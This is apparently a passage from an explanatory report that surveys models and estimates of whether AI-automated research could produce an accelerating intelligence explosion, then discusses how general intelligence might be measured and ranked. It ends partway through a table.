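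The link can also weaken as AI advances, so that acceleration is temporary. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. For example, suppose that training a model depends on two algorithms that each use half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that algorithm's compute use to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

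The loop could be stronger than the simple model implies, because that model holds compute fixed, while a company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar loop, in which higher economic output pays for further research. With software research fully automated and 5% automation in other sectors, its simulation reaches a mathematical singularity within six years.

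*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one for epidemics. If the number is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and if it is below 1, to a smaller one. For Jones's equation, the number is λ/β, which is again the returns ratio.

Burtsev shows that the returns ratio can be below 1 inside every company and above 1 across the industry. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 units at that company in the next cycle and 0.4 units at its rival. Neither company could keep the process going alone, but together they turn each unit into 1.1. Estimating the ratio from one company's own work could therefore make an explosion look less likely than it is.

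### Solomonoff's model

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave an early model of the loop, in which machines could do computer science as well as people. The computing power that a dollar buys was then doubling about every four years. He assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial, so once machines had doubled that number, the doubling time would fall to two years. The model left out both crowding and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

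Solomonoff's equations reach infinity after about 11 years if people spend $10 million a year on the machines, a tenth of what it would cost to match the whole human community. Spending ten times as much shortens this to under five years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to a little over 21, so the time changes much less than the spending does.

The simplified version of this model, in which successive doublings take two years, one year and six months, is Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = 0. These values assume that researchers never reduce each other's productivity and that new ideas never get harder to find. With the table's middle values, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and the same two-year first doubling, the model reaches infinity after about 30 years instead of four.

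Solomonoff gave a reason why λ might even exceed 1. In an afterthought to the paper, he argued that a machine with several times a person's capacity would be far more productive than that many separate scientists, because its parts could share ideas in complete detail. Estimates of crowding are based on human researchers, so they don't settle whether he was right about machines.

He didn't take the infinity literally, but he expected the machines to increase the scientific community's capacity at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

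### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With AI doing the research, growth in Jones's equation can fade, stay exponential or become faster than exponential, in which case it always reaches infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, shows that this link between faster-than-exponential growth and infinity is a side effect of describing returns as a power of A.

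Ord considers any rule dA/dt = f(A), where the speed of improvement depends on the current level, A. The time A takes to become infinite is the sum of the times needed for each small step upwards, which is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. Growth is singular if this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition.

Some rules, such as f(A) = A × log(A), give super-exponential growth but fail this test. Suppose a system starts at 2 and reaches 4 after six months. Under this rule it reaches 16 after a year, 256 after 18 months and 65,536 after two years. These values are 2 to the power of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the exponent doubles every six months, but A is still finite on every date. If f(A) were A squared, a system that also went from 2 to 4 in the first six months would reach infinity after a year.

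This kind of growth could happen if AI researchers shared ideas, making each one more productive in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred this rule because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But even slight crowding could push growth below this narrow range. If continuous equations were the right description, Ord would treat the range as a minor detail.

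### Each trip around the loop takes time

Continuous equations treat an AI as if it improved a little at every instant and used each gain immediately. In practice, someone has to find an improvement, build it into a new system, test that system and deploy it. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the "generation time", a term borrowed from the study of populations and diseases.

A self-improvement loop cannot produce a singularity if each cycle takes a fixed amount of time. If a cycle takes three months, only 40 fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so the total after ten years is finite, however quickly the gains grow. Growth can still be enormous. If the gain in each cycle is the square of the current level, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in five cycles.

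For growth to be singular, infinitely many generations must fit into a finite time, so the time each one takes must shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the generations take 12 months, 6 months, 4 months, 3 months and so on (12 divided by the generation number), the total eventually passes any limit. If each takes half as long as the last, as in the simplified version of Solomonoff's model, the total is finite. Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with an early version of this result. There is no singularity if the machines' speed rises in proportion to the generation number, so that the tenth generation is 10 times as fast as the first, but there is one if speed rises with the square of the generation number.

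Ord states the general result as a theorem. Growth is singular if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the generation times don't have a finite total, larger gains can't make growth singular.

Two loops adapted from Ord's examples show that this may matter little in practice. Both start at 1, and the first pass through each takes a year.

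- In one loop, the trips take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, and each trip multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. After 25 months, A is a number with 620 digits. The loop is not singular.
- In the other loop, the trips get shorter very slightly faster, and the gains are only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. After 25 months, A is about 3. This loop is singular, but it takes about 101 years to reach infinity.

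Anyone living through both loops would call the first one the explosion. Whether growth is singular depends on the very distant end of the curve, so knowing the answer gives little idea of how much will change in the next few years.

Training is the slow step that has received the most attention. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is a rough research note on what happens if every new generation of AI needs a full training run, which then took about three months. Its central guess, with wide uncertainty, is that software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. (In the two accelerating cases in the table, the number is about 3 and 10.)

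To double the pace of the whole loop, a company would also have to halve the length of its training runs. It could use a sixth doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. Retraining would therefore make acceleration take about 20% longer, though the delay would be much longer if companies couldn't split training across enough chips.

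The delay is also longer if AI takes over research suddenly, before training runs have had time to get shorter. In one of the note's simulations, software reaches infinity after 5 months if improvements take effect immediately, 10 months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if it lasts 100 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs are already much shorter when it starts, or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

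These simulations reach infinity only because they let retraining speed up without limit. Ord's theorem implies that any minimum time for each cycle of the loop, even a day, would rule out the infinity, but growth could still be extremely rapid before that minimum took effect.

Burtsev concludes that extra money and researchers can make each cycle more productive, but the delay before an improvement leads to better research limits how fast small gains can multiply. If the reproduction number is 2 and the delay is six months, a small lead can double at most once every six months.

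### How an explosion would probably unfold

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that manages its own work. But these improve only a small part of the system, and they would probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changed. Better training methods take months to pay off, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. He therefore suggests that an explosion might have four phases:

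1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research, and the generation time falls. The growth rate keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. If each trip still multiplies efficiency by the same factor, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Efficiency approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

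A numerical example shows how the second phase turns into the third. Suppose each trip doubles efficiency, the first trip takes a year, and each later trip is 10% shorter than the one before. With no minimum trip time, efficiency would become infinite after ten years. If no trip can take less than a month, acceleration ends after a little over nine years, when efficiency has risen about 17-million-fold. After that, efficiency doubles every month.

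However, software might reach its efficiency limit before the fast, steady phase begins. If software in this example could get only a thousand times more efficient, it would reach that limit after six and a half years, when a round of self-improvement would still take nearly five months.

Nobody knows how far self-improvement could go before it stops. Ord points out that an intelligence explosion could end long before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, which is where people often imagine it ending. Neural networks may have limits that other kinds of AI do not, there may be too little training data on some subjects, or the system may become too complicated to improve. Burtsev adds that a scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration.

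Feedback can bring AI milestones forward by years even if the reproduction number exceeds 1 only briefly or never reaches it. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the number rises slightly above 1 and falls back before AI reaches broad human-level competence. AI reaches that level after about 13 years, compared with 24 years without feedback. In another, the number never reaches 1, but superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner than without feedback. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate the possibilities, so these results are not forecasts.

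These curves describe efficiency rather than intelligence, and even unlimited efficiency might not make an AI good at everything. Ord notes that much recent progress came from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work.

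Ord thinks that growth could be dangerously fast without heading to infinity, since a steady tenfold speed-up could be enough even if the curve kept its old shape.

### Why early measurements cannot settle the question

Suppose AI efficiency grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. Growth so far would be super-exponential, and the simple model would imply that efficiency would eventually become infinite. But Ord points out that it never would if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month.

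The blow-up condition depends on returns at every future level of efficiency, and a returns ratio above 1 today could later fall below 1, or the reverse. Ord therefore regards measurements of today's ratio as real but limited evidence about whether growth will be singular. He would also look at how returns are changing, and at how far and how quickly the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

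Measurement error makes even the simple model hard to apply. In the table, the case that reaches infinity after 7.5 years and the case that fades both start with a six-month doubling. The second doubling takes 5.6 months in the former and 6.4 months in the latter, a difference of about 25 days. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates of how fast AI algorithms are improving overall, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, which imply doubling times of 6.6 and 3.6 months. These estimates of the current doubling time differ by three months, but researchers would have to detect a difference of less than one month to tell the two cases apart after a year.

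A company can speed up progress by spending more, so measuring progress more precisely would not be enough to show whether self-improvement is speeding up. Burtsev argues that a more informative sign would be each gain in AI's research ability contributing more to the next. To detect that, a company would have to measure how much its AI contributes to each new model, and how much of that contribution survives testing and training and makes the next model better at research.

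## Do harder ideas and scarce computing power stop the loop?

Economists have two main objections to a software intelligence explosion, one driven by better algorithms alone while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. The first is that good ideas may run out faster than AI can add researchers. The second is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, so extra AI researchers may achieve little without extra chips. Both are serious, but on present evidence the second is harder to answer.

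### Ideas are getting harder to find

The standard evidence on ideas is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. They found a returns ratio of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, and a replication in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gave about 0.25. At a ratio of 0.32, doubling cumulative research raises productivity by only about 25%, and doubling productivity takes almost nine times as much cumulative research. If AI software were like the rest of the economy, self-improvement would fade quickly.

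But a field can have a returns ratio above 1 even while its ideas are getting harder to find. Transistors are a striking example. The eighteenfold rise in research effort between 1971 and 2014 amounts to about four doublings, and over the same period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That is a returns ratio of about 5. So a favourite example of ideas getting harder comes from a field with a ratio far above 1. (It produced no explosion, because more transistors did not produce more chip designers.)

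### Estimates for software

The best data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each update adds. Since Elo has no true zero, Epoch AI converted the points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement. Epoch measured research input by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting ratio was about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is quite possible.

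Epoch AI made rougher estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of program that solve mathematical problems. In each field it had only an average rate of improvement over several years, so each estimate rests on a single data point. It measured research input by the number of authors publishing relevant work. Each field's median estimate was above 1, but none was statistically significant, and Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result.

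Some of these estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency for the simple model, which depends on how much compute it takes to run an AI researcher. The computer vision data measure how much compute it takes to train a system, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice a system needs. For those two fields, a value of 1 does not necessarily separate a loop that speeds up from one that fades.

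Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson nevertheless had little other evidence when they judged, in the 2025 Forethought report, that r was probably above 1. They started with the computer vision estimate of about 1.4 and adjusted it, partly to allow for software that makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, which required more speculative assumptions.

For language models, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* counts research in two ways. Counting published papers on language processing gives a central estimate above 1, but it is very uncertain. Paper counts also miss ideas from other fields. For example, many language models use "residual connections", a design feature that owes much to work on computer vision.

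The other method counts what OpenAI put into research after late 2022. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute is weighted at two-thirds, roughly its estimated share of research spending, total input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold, so r was about 0.96. OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including academics would lower the measured growth in research input and raise r.

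All these estimates describe research by people, and AI systems doing research may run out of ideas sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report a 2026 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and returns to spending on them fell much more slowly. The agents' result came from a single run, and newer models may do better, but the test suggests that buying more AI labour is not yet equivalent to hiring more people.

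### The answer changes with the measure of progress

Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1 because they estimate that research input and AI training efficiency both roughly tripled each year. Other measures of software progress give very different rates. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of about sixfold a year when researchers combine results from many benchmarks. The highest figure Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

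The next table keeps research input tripling each year and changes only the measure of progress. The last column uses Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model, in which a company gets more research done for each point its AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It shows the smallest increase in research per point that would make acceleration self-sustaining.

| Measure of software progress | Yearly gain | Implied r | Extra research needed per ECI point |
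|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small language models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| Initial training of the largest language models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| Initial training, overall estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| Results across many benchmarks | 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

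Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet reached the 15% threshold. They compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 ECI points higher. At the start of that period, studies had found no clear benefit from AI coding tools. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high.

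That conclusion depends on the measure of progress. If the rest of the calculation stays the same, 9% per point falls just short of the threshold on the sixfold measure and passes it on the tenfold one. The size of an ECI point makes no difference, because halving it would halve the research each point needs to add but double the number of points gained from the same improvement in software.

The table also makes the evidence look more consistent than it is, since the rates of progress come from different periods and research input grew faster in some than in others. Cunningham and colleagues add that the research gain per point is probably rising. The estimates of r are therefore compatible with either a fading or an accelerating loop, and choosing between them depends mostly on what one counts as software progress.

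### What extra researchers can do without extra chips

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that research effort grows in proportion to AI labour. But AI research needs experiments as well as thought. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't.

Suppose that research output is

1 ÷ (0.5/L + 0.5/C)

where L is labour and C is compute, and both start at 1. If compute stays at 1, ten times as much labour gives 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times the output. Even unlimited labour only doubles it.

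Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows how output grows under four formulas when compute stays fixed.

| Research output | σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of L and C (perfect substitutes) | Infinite | 1.5 | 5.5 | 500 | No limit |
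| Square root of L × C (borderline) | 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| Weak complements | 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 ÷ (0.5/L + 0.5/C) (stronger complements) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

The weak-complements row follows an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. Progress at a third of that limit would still count as an intelligence explosion for as long as it lasted. A limit of 2 times would rule one out unless companies also got more chips.

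*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the long-run condition for explosive growth in each case. If labour and compute are substitutes, software improves explosively when r is above 1, as in the simple model. In the borderline case, r multiplied by labour's share of research must be above 1. If labour and compute are complements, explosive growth requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

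Even in the borderline case, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts all of its estimates of r below 1, because it gives labour a share of about one-third and so divides each estimate by three. Dividing by three also brings every row in the table of progress measures below 1, including the tenfold one, where r drops from 2.1 to 0.7. If compute matters this much to research, the dispute over how fast software has been improving hardly affects the answer.

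Compute will not stay fixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If labour and compute are strong complements, research can still grow about as fast as the chip supply, but plentiful AI labour can't make it grow much faster.

People could be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways in which better software helps research. It gets more AI labour out of each chip, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If C in the formula above stood for human labour instead of compute, unlimited copies of the same AI would again only double output. But if AI became capable enough to cut the weight on human work from 0.5 to 0.1, the ceiling would rise from 2 to 10. The paper's model leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether greater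 capability would overcome those limits.

### Why the same data gave opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate σ for real companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, and looked at how much research compute each company used per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

With compute itself as the input, the estimate of σ was about 2.6. As compute got cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as economists expect when one input can easily replace another.

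Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The estimate changed so much because the leading models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Each full-size experiment therefore became more expensive relative to a researcher, yet companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as though researchers could not replace the experiments.

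The version with full-size experiments is more realistic, but its data are very weak. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, although the model depends on how that number changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter only if the true ratio changed over time, but nobody has shown that it stayed constant.

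The finding that compute and labour are substitutes is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.6 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. They also point out that accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate if raw compute were the right input. Both results rest on only 27 yearly observations from four companies, so neither is strong evidence.

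### Do small experiments lead to better large models?

Researchers could get around a shortage of compute by testing ideas on small models, if the results carry over to large ones. Whether they do is a crux of the debate, Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. His team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most are roughly the ones that take the most compute to discover and check.

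According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and others, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that better algorithms made training 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. Some of what looks like progress in software may therefore depend on companies training ever larger models.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Suppose an AI's capability equals its training compute multiplied by either the quality of its algorithms or its training compute, whichever is smaller. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Making the algorithms a hundred times better leaves capability at 100, because there is too little compute to use them fully. Doubling the compute as well raises capability to 400. If AI progress worked this way, estimates of r from years when compute was growing fast would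 greatly overstate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a good reply, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because companies were planning large training runs. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well on a small scale, as university groups with little compute already do to some extent. The historical pattern may therefore reflect what researchers were looking for more than which algorithms can be found.

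Data could be another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering the text used to train models seems to give a one-off gain, but AI systems might keep designing new practice tasks for their successors. Other researchers think most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the data they have, which would make a data shortage less of a threat.

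### Lambert's brakes

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert's doubts concern how AI research works in practice. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress (and related brakes on an intelligence explosion)*, he predicts that AI will get better at many tasks at once instead of becoming superhuman in a few narrow ones. He thinks AI will be far better than people at completing a coding task or finding a bug, but that largely the same constraints will still limit software development.

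Lambert also argues that machine-learning research is too messy to speed up greatly just by writing code faster and using compute more efficiently. In his view, past increases in the speed of research came from more compute, not from more able researchers. Because the leading companies are so short of compute, he doubts they would let AI researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of it.

Those who expect a fast explosion agree that automating coding would not be enough. They expect the largest speed-ups only once AI can do the whole job, including choosing which experiments to run. They think AI could learn to choose them by predicting the results of training runs, or by practising on small experiments where it can easily check whether an idea worked. Lambert doubts that recent progress is giving models the scientific reasoning and intuition this would take.

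The argument about company budgets is weaker, because if AI researchers made software improve much faster, the savings could pay for the compute they used. Genewein and colleagues report that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, partly because of better software, so even a modest speed-up would be worth a lot to a company with many customers. Companies also seem willing to give AI more compute when it is useful. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But that compute was for writing code, and compute for experiments may be scarcer.

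### Experiments that could narrow the range

Better experiments could reveal more than further analysis of the same company records. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they improve the software. It also suggests testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

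Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to vary the number of researchers as well as the amount of compute. This would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

The manager survey would probably not settle whether compute is a bottleneck. In the table of formulas, doubling labour multiplies output by between 1.3 and 1.5, and managers probably couldn't judge such small differences. Multiplying labour by a thousand multiplies output by between 2 and 500, depending on the formula. A test with growing numbers of AI copies, like the one suggested earlier for measuring what copies add, could reach the scale where the formulas differ this much, if the compute for experiments stayed fixed. Repeating the test on the largest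 models would need enough compute for a full training run, so only a few companies could do it.

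## Can general intelligence be ranked on a single scale?

Measuring how fast intelligence is growing requires knowing which of two systems is more intelligent. That is easy to judge if one is at least as good as the other at every task, but hard if each is better at some tasks.

Suppose system A scores 90 on one ability and 40 on another, while system B scores 60 and 65. The table shows four ways to combine the scores.

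| Method | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 65 | 62.5 | A |
| Weights of 30% and 70% | 55 | 63.5 | B |
| Geometric mean (square root of the two scores multiplied together) | 60 | 62.4 | B |
| Equal weights, with the first test marked so that 90 becomes 80 and 60 stays the same | 60 | 62.5 | B |

With a weighted average, A scores higher overall only if the first ability gets more than about 45% of the weight. B has the higher geometric mean because its scores are more even. In the last row, A still beats B on the first test, but by less, which reverses the overall result. So a weighted average needs an interval scale for each ability, even if we only want a ranking.

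### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious attempt to settle the weights comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of an agent π. V is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in an environment μ. The sum (Σ) covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within this limit. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that needs 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits gets about a millionth.

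The formula puts simple agents in a sensible order. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can do only one fairly complicated thing. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment. A program that also remembers its previous action scores higher still because it can learn, for example, to alternate between two buttons. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward, scores highest. No computer could run AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score.

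Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that, with these weights, an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that can be described in 100 bits or fewer, even though almost all environments need more.

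A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly, the "reference machine" that runs it. Switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits. That is harmless for many purposes, but a 20-bit change makes an environment's weight about a million times larger or smaller.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score. In one environment, the agent first presses one of two buttons. One brings the maximum reward, and the other brings no reward, ever. Leike and Hutter choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent that presses the right button first then scores above 0.999, and one that presses the wrong button first scores below 0.001, whatever else either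 can do. By similar methods, they prove that a version of AIXI designed for one machine can score close to zero on another. They also prove that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, gets almost the maximum score on some machine, and they call the measure "entirely subjective".

Even if nobody would choose such a contrived machine, we still need to decide which machine to use, and Leike and Hutter report that the search for a natural one has failed so far. Requiring that a standard machine can easily imitate the chosen one only moves the problem to the choice of standard. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a practical version of the test and found that minor changes to one simple machine made little difference, but that result doesn't identify which machine to start from.

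Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still used the measure in 2026 to describe a continuum from human-level AI to superintelligence, though they say they don't mean it literally. Part of the ranking is the same on every machine, because an agent that does better than another in every environment always scores higher. For any other pair of agents, the choice of machine can decide which one scores higher.

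### Intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who may learn faster, is as intelligent as an adult, who can do more. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives priority to learning, defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how unfamiliar the tasks are. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the reasoning: developers can produce skill with enough training data, so a high test score need not reflect any general ability to reason.

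This is a good objection to equating intelligence with test scores, but measuring learning efficiency doesn't produce a single ranking either. Suppose one system gets 80% of answers right after 10 examples but never exceeds 85%. Another needs 100 examples to reach 80%, but reaches 99% after 1,000. The first is the more efficient learner if the job requires 80% accuracy, but the second is if it requires 95%.

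Comparing people with language models is harder. A model may pick up a new task from a few examples, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People start with whatever evolution built into the brain. Chollet's definition accounts for both advantages, but applying it requires deciding how much training text is equivalent to what people inherit from evolution.

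Universal intelligence raises a similar difficulty. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a method of learning, so it should be compared with the whole process that produces a language model rather than with the finished model. Ranking finished models could give a different order from ranking the methods that produced them.

### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which underlies most modern intelligence tests, and scores each out of 10 points.

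| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

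GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on every row, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, though the weights do affect the size of the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores because the total could mislead. For example, a system with no long-term memory could score 90 points despite having a form of "amnesia".

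Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding up the points lets a strength in one area make up for a complete failure in another. Using almost the same scores, he gives GPT-5 58% by the ordinary average, 16% by the geometric mean and 24% by his own measure, which averages over several such methods. He argues that 24% is more realistic, partly because it is closer to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning that Chollet helped to design. That comparison is weak support, because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human-level ability are different quantities.

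The 16% also depends heavily on how Fourati handles one score. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, which would make a true geometric mean zero, so he replaces that score with a tiny positive number. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on that ability, the geometric mean would have been about 39%. Fourati accepts that no single number, including his own, can fully capture general intelligence.

The definition of AGI avoids the weighting problem because a score of 100% requires full marks on every ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems tested in 2025 failed because they did not meet this requirement, however well they did on some abilities. But a pass mark cannot rank the systems that fail it, or those that go far beyond it. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so the scale cannot give a higher mathematics score to the AI that,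 according to Genewein and colleagues, later produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

### The general factor in people

Another approach is to let the test results determine the weights. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The average correlation between two tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.)

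If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.5, a single underlying factor could account for all the correlations and for half of the variation in scores. Psychologists call this factor g, for general intelligence. In real groups of tests, it accounts for about 40% to 50% of the variation. Researchers choose the tests, but the correlations determine how much each test counts toward a person's g score, with more weight given to tests that correlate more strongly with the others.

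The factor predicts how well people do at school and at work, but it need not correspond to any single thing in the brain. Godfrey Thomson explained in 1916 how it could arise without one. Suppose the mind contains thousands of independent processes, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about half their processes, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. Analysts would find a general factor that explained about half the variation, although no general ability existed.

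### The general factor in language models

Researchers have since applied the same kind of analysis to AI, treating each language model as a test-taker. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors: comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension was correlated with both language modelling (0.43) and reasoning (0.51), so the three factors were not independent.

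Later studies found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac had the largest sample, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten popular tests. Krakauer had complete results for only 19 models.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | A suite of language tasks | 33% of the shared variation | Two |
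| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | One, for knowledge and reading |
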